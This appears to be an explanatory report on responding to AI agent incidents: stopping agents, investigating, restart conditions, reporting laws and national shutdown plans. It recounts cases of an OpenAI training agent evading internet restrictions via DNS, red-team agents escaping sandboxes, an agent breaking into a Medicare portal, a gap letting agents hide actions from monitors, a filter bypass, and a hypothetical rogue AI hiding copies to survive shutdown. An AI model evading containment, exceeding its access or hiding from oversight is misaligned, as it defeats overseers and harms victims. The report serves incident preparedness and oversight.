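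The researchers based the rules on the test collections' descriptions of the risks, so the high detection rates apply to harms someone had foreseen. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, and some rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

A more serious problem is that the agent that caused the incident also judges and repairs it. *AIR* acknowledges that this approach depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggests passing uncertain cases to a person. The experiments did not test an agent that hides what it has done, or many copies failing at once. An operator could reasonably use a system like this to clean up ordinary accidents quickly, as long as something outside the agent can still stop it.

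### Finding out what happened

After the stop, investigators must find out what the agent did, which credentials it touched and how it got in. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine after the July attack. One person spending a minute on each would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. The company gave the full log to AI agents, and within hours they had reconstructed the timeline, mapped the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity.

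The company switched to a downloadable model after commercial models refused this work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack, when access was less useful.

An operator should therefore have its tools ready. It can test whether its chosen model will analyse the log of an old incident, including the attack commands, and should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, since the filters may change. It also needs a computer that can run a downloadable model if the commercial one refuses, and someone who knows how to start that model. A business as small as the shoe shop probably won't buy such a computer, but it can check in advance whether a security company has one.

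AI analysis can be wrong, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate. Investigators can test the analysis by reading a random sample of the events it labels harmless. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those labels are wrong. Among 17,000 events, a 1% error rate would still mean 170 missed actions. Replacing every credential the intruder could have reached is therefore safer than replacing only those on the AI system's list.

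### Conditions for a restart

The pressure to restart begins as soon as the agent stops, because customers are waiting and the visible harm has ended. The shop should set its conditions for restarting before an incident, when nobody is tired or losing money. For the refund agent, the conditions might be:

| Condition | What the shop needs to see |
|---|---|
| Someone has identified the cause | A test copy repeats refunds when confirmations are late, and the corrected version doesn't |
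| The agent has no leftover access | The payment company refuses the old credential, and a search finds no stray accounts, scheduled jobs or saved notes |
| Monitoring is in place | A simulated run of repeated refunds sets off an alarm that reaches the person on call |
| A named person approves | The operations manager has read the evidence for the other three conditions and signed |

The first condition is the hardest to meet because an AI model may not repeat its mistake when staff try to reproduce it. If the shop can't find the cause, it can restart the agent with fewer permissions, for example by letting it draft refunds that a person sends. Without a named approver, a restart can happen by default because each team assumes that another has checked. OpenAI's evaluations resumed on 7 July after partial fixes, before staff understood the wider problem.

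Operators can also restart a system in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. That summer, it restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each piece of work before allowing it to resume. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The shop could similarly restart one refund agent on a quiet morning, with a low cap on refunds, and wait a few days before restarting the other nine.

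### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the details from OpenAI's report. The agent's task was to find information about the writer of a blog post, using clues and a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request. It then found that the environment's DNS service, which looks up websites' numerical addresses, could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to a chatbot. It asked for the capital of France as a test, got the right answer and sent 18 more questions.

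The monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff became confused about whether it was supposed to stop. They stopped it by hand 168 minutes after the agent reached the service, about 150 minutes after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

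TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch in its headline. The automatic stop did fail, but staff could still stop the run by hand, and they spent the hours deciding whether to. When an automatic stop fails without warning, people may wrongly assume that the run is still going because it didn't need to be stopped. An alert should include whether the automatic stop worked and, if it didn't, an instruction to stop the run at once.

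The delay also reflects badly on OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. The rule probably covered this run, and if so, staff took about five times as long as it allows. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for other gaps. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalised this behaviour. It restricted the DNS service to a short list of domains and added two independent blocks, each meant to be sufficient alone.

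OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The company decided on the wider pause later, so that pause was probably slightly shorter. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluation.

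OpenAI searched for other gaps by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents used badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the problems they found, and that it improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

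This restart appears to have been much better than the one in July, because OpenAI knew the cause, looked for other routes and strengthened its monitoring. But neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) names the person who approved it. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity in late October, so it restarted without knowing everything they had done.

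It is harder to judge how much the tests prove. OpenAI concluded that no way onto the internet was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would detect, and the monitors detected one in September. OpenAI had also attacked and strengthened its research environments during its August pause, but an agent still found the DNS gap about a month later. A more capable model may find gaps that the agents in these tests missed.

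Outside checks are limited too. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. As of 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, neither organisation had verified the fixes.

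## Involving other organisations and governments

The operator of an AI agent usually controls only part of what the agent uses. Other organisations own the systems it reaches, the model that chooses its actions and often the machines it runs on. Each of them knows part of what is happening and has some of the power to stop the harm.

| Organisation | What it is likely to know | What it can stop |
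|---|---|---|
| Victim | What the agent did on the victim's systems | The agent's access to those systems |
| Operator | The agent's task, permissions and normal behaviour | The agent's tools and credentials |
| Developer of the model | Whether other customers' agents have the same fault | The model, for one customer or for all |
| Cloud provider | Who rents a machine and what else they run | The machine |
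| Government | What several victims have reported | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop |

Suppose an update to a model makes refund agents at 400 shops pay every refund twice. Each shop sees only its own losses and may spend hours looking for a fault in its own records. The developer could withdraw the update for everyone, but it needs a few shops to call before it can recognise the pattern. In the July attack, only OpenAI could stop the agents, although Hugging Face could shut the intruder out.

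*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt AI systems, lists six places to interrupt an agent, from the model down to the power supply. The operator typically controls the agent's tools and sometimes the server its program runs on. The model provider, cloud company, chip maker and electricity supplier control the rest.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

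The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates this to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

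| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has a record of it, 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI's record, 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email | The agency's security team sees the email, 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| OpenAI's email | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 9 days |

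OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past runs for misbehaviour. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

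The email then went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, but nobody there saw the message until a routine mailbox check the next afternoon. Staff began to check the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, five days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI had made contact. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the breach.

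The breach did little harm. The portal held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But the late notice left Services Australia exposed. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into the agency's server that the agency didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it. The delay also meant that investigators started late. In September the government described the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare as entirely normal, but the later documents describe an attempt to reach non-public data.

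An operator can prepare by adding outside contacts to each agent's record. A shoe shop, for example, would list the payment company's fraud desk, the model developer's security team and the national cybersecurity agency. It should check that someone answers each number at night. If its agent harms a stranger, the shop should telephone the victim rather than rely on a public mailbox, and explain what the agent did, when, which accounts it used and whether it is still running.

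### Reporting duties and their deadlines

Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The deadlines below come from the laws as their legislatures passed them.

| Law | Who must report to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to national authorities | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Enacted, but the EU has postponed the main duties on these systems |
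| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable) to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to an authority such as the police | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

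High-risk AI systems are those used in areas such as hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the start dates for duties on these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Under a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, still two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the state laws probably would not have covered this breach. Perez quotes one kind of incident that both laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The other kinds in California's law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nothing published about the Medicare agent fits these descriptions. Even when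 an incident qualifies, the laws require the developer to tell the state, not the victim.

These deadlines are also better suited to learning from an incident than to stopping it. If the shoe shop's agent kept repeating refunds for 72 hours, the shop would lose £4.32 million. Prompt reports could still help other operators find the same fault before it harms them.

### Who may order a stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others. The shoe shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop may never have a legal right to a stop button.

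The organisation using an AI system has the power to press its stop button and, as Perez points out, no public authority may do so. National authorities can, however, order a dangerous system off the market, and the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

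Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop an AI system or be able to stop it. Only three of the seven apply while a system is running: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. Perez had earlier found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm.

Vietnam's law divides responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no office is organised to use it.

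Seven out of 40 is a low proportion partly because of what the 40 include. Thirteen are US state laws about companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, most of which could not be legally binding. All seven binding requirements are among the other 18. The gaps in those seven are more worrying than the proportion. Perez found that none of them fully covers how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when the system may run again. None covers the servers that agents run on, the chips in those servers or the power supply.

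### Proposals before the US Congress

Several US bills would go further, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. As of 26 November, the bill was still in a House committee, and it will lapse if Congress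 does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill, but the bill probably would not have covered it. The bill excludes events during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The Medicare breach, which became public two months after the bill was introduced, also began in an internal test.

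The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The bill appears to have made little progress since August, because a group of business leaders was still calling for mandatory incident reporting in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

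A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that the bill, as introduced in July, would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In November, one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws, but the other had not agreed to the change. Companies should therefore prepare to meet the state deadlines.

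### The US directive of 12 June 2026

The US government has already stopped an AI model without any of these bills. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations, but Fable 5 had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

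Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A company with verified records of its users might have cut off only the people the order covered. Such records take months to build, so a developer that wants to be able to cut off only some users has to start preparing long before it receives an order.

The government cited a demonstrated way around the filters to justify the order, but it disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

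It is hard to judge who was right. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic. A proven way around the filters was a good reason to act quickly if they were all that kept the public from dangerous abilities, but withdrawing these two models would have done little for safety if other public models could do the same things.

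Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The return depended on evidence that the stated problem had been fixed. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Operators can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their own agents, as the order shows. If the shoe shop's refund agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday, perhaps after paying refunds it had not yet recorded. The shop can prepare by deciding which work staff would take over and by testing any backup model in advance.

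### Preparing for loss of control

An order to one developer may not be enough if AI systems are operating outside anyone's control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that governments had no common way to recognise such a loss of control. Detection relied largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. There was also no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

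They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on warning signs, and to track large amounts of computing power. Developers would write rules for escalating concerns, rehearse them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment. Governments would consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Most of this would be useful even if loss of control never happens. Clear escalation rules might have helped OpenAI's staff in June 2026, and reporting channels might have shortened the Medicare delay.

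Gruetzemacher matches measures to the severity of the incident as well as its kind. Accidents call for automatic halts prepared in advance, while adversarial systems call for measures that officials authorise one step at a time.

| Severity | Accident | Adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no significant restriction of critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the threat |
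| Class 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separating parts of the national network, emergency controls on computing | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing, a coordinated international response |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders | Shutting down power and production |

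The reasoning is that an AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity to operate at scale, so people can contain it by cutting these off, even if they don't know what it is going to do. If an automatic halt mechanism fails, the systems should disconnect rather than keep running. But Gruetzemacher considers automation mostly unsuitable for Class 2, because a mistaken shutdown there could be catastrophic.

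Containment may not remove an adversarial system. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical examples, a system hides pieces of itself on consumers' devices before a shutdown. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the system when reports suggest that governments are lifting restrictions, so ending the shutdown would restart the incident. Governments could replace the infrastructure before reconnecting it, but that would be extremely expensive.

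In some scenarios, nobody can regain control, so a response plan is useless and only earlier preparation can help. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. Another suggestion is to give every large power system a physical off switch that nobody can bypass through a computer.

### The damage a shutdown would do

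Shutting down networks would interrupt payments, deliveries and medical services within hours. Gruetzemacher expects an interruption of several days to cause severe shortages, because supply chains now depend on digital systems. A power shutdown would be even worse because it would affect water supplies and life-support equipment. Losing gas in winter could be especially dangerous in cold countries. A widespread shutdown of infrastructure could affect billions of people.

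Shutting down a network could hinder the response, because responders may lose their monitoring and the remote controls they use to stop agents, and officials would find it harder to coordinate. A data centre with its own generators might keep running for hours or days after public electricity is cut.

Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out the chances that the alarm is false and that the shutdown fails. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, q the chance that the shutdown would end it, L the loss if nobody acts and C the damage from the shutdown. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile only if

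p × q × L > C.

Suppose shutting down a country's networks would cost £30 billion, and officials put both p and q at 50%. The threat would have to put more than £120 billion at risk, four times the cost of the shutdown.

Preparation can lower C. Gruetzemacher recommends stronger food and medicine supplies and backup power, partly because leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that might starve people. These measures would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are easier to justify than measures useful only against rogue AI. But governments have largely ignored existing research on feeding people after a catastrophe, which casts doubt on Gruetzemacher's claim that such preparations are politically easy.

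### Who could authorise a national shutdown

Gruetzemacher proposes that each step require approval from a more senior level than the last, with the highest political authority deciding on Class 2. No such arrangement for AI is publicly known. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security power over developers' systems, but not over public networks or electricity. General emergency laws may fill part of the gap. The US Communications Act, for example, lets the president close or take over wired communications in war or under threat of war, although it is unclear whether an out-of-control AI system would qualify.

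A decision made during an emergency might come too late, so officials could agree the thresholds in advance, as the shoe shop does when it decides who may stop each agent. They would also need to name substitutes and arrange a way to reach them when networks are down. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility of a rule that starts a shutdown by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. Such a rule would allow a shutdown even if leaders were cut off, but an ordinary network failure could then black out a country.

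The most serious objection to such powers is that leaders could misuse them. Governments have already cut off the internet during protests and elections. The public would struggle to check a claim that an AI system is out of control, and an extreme claim can make almost any shutdown look worthwhile. If officials say that £100 trillion is at stake, the £30 billion shutdown is worthwhile under the formula even when the chance that the threat is real is only about 0.06%, with q still at 50%. The government did not publish its reasoning even for the June directive, which had far smaller consequences. A law could require officials to give reasons for an order, make the order expire after a few days and allow a court to review it. These limits would hinder abuse more than they would delay the first hours of a response.

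The evidence for national plans is also weak. Nobody has used these measures against an AI system that was out of control, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect such a system or verify that the threat is real. To choose a column in the table, responders need to know whether the incident is an accident or adversarial, and they may not know for days. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that certainty is unlikely to come quickly, yet would require very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown. That requirement may confine governments to the smaller measures, which are also the ones they can test. Gruetzemacher also suggests that credible shutdown plans could deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this is conjecture.

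A network shutdown is less effective if some countries don't take part. If copies of a system are running in 20 countries and 19 shut down their networks, the copies in the last country can keep working and spread again once the others reconnect. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could handle a widely distributed system without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Vermeer, in work for RAND that Gruetzemacher cites, considers a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult. Governments could start with smaller arrangements, such as duty officers in each country who can phone one another to ask for a particular server to be disconnected.
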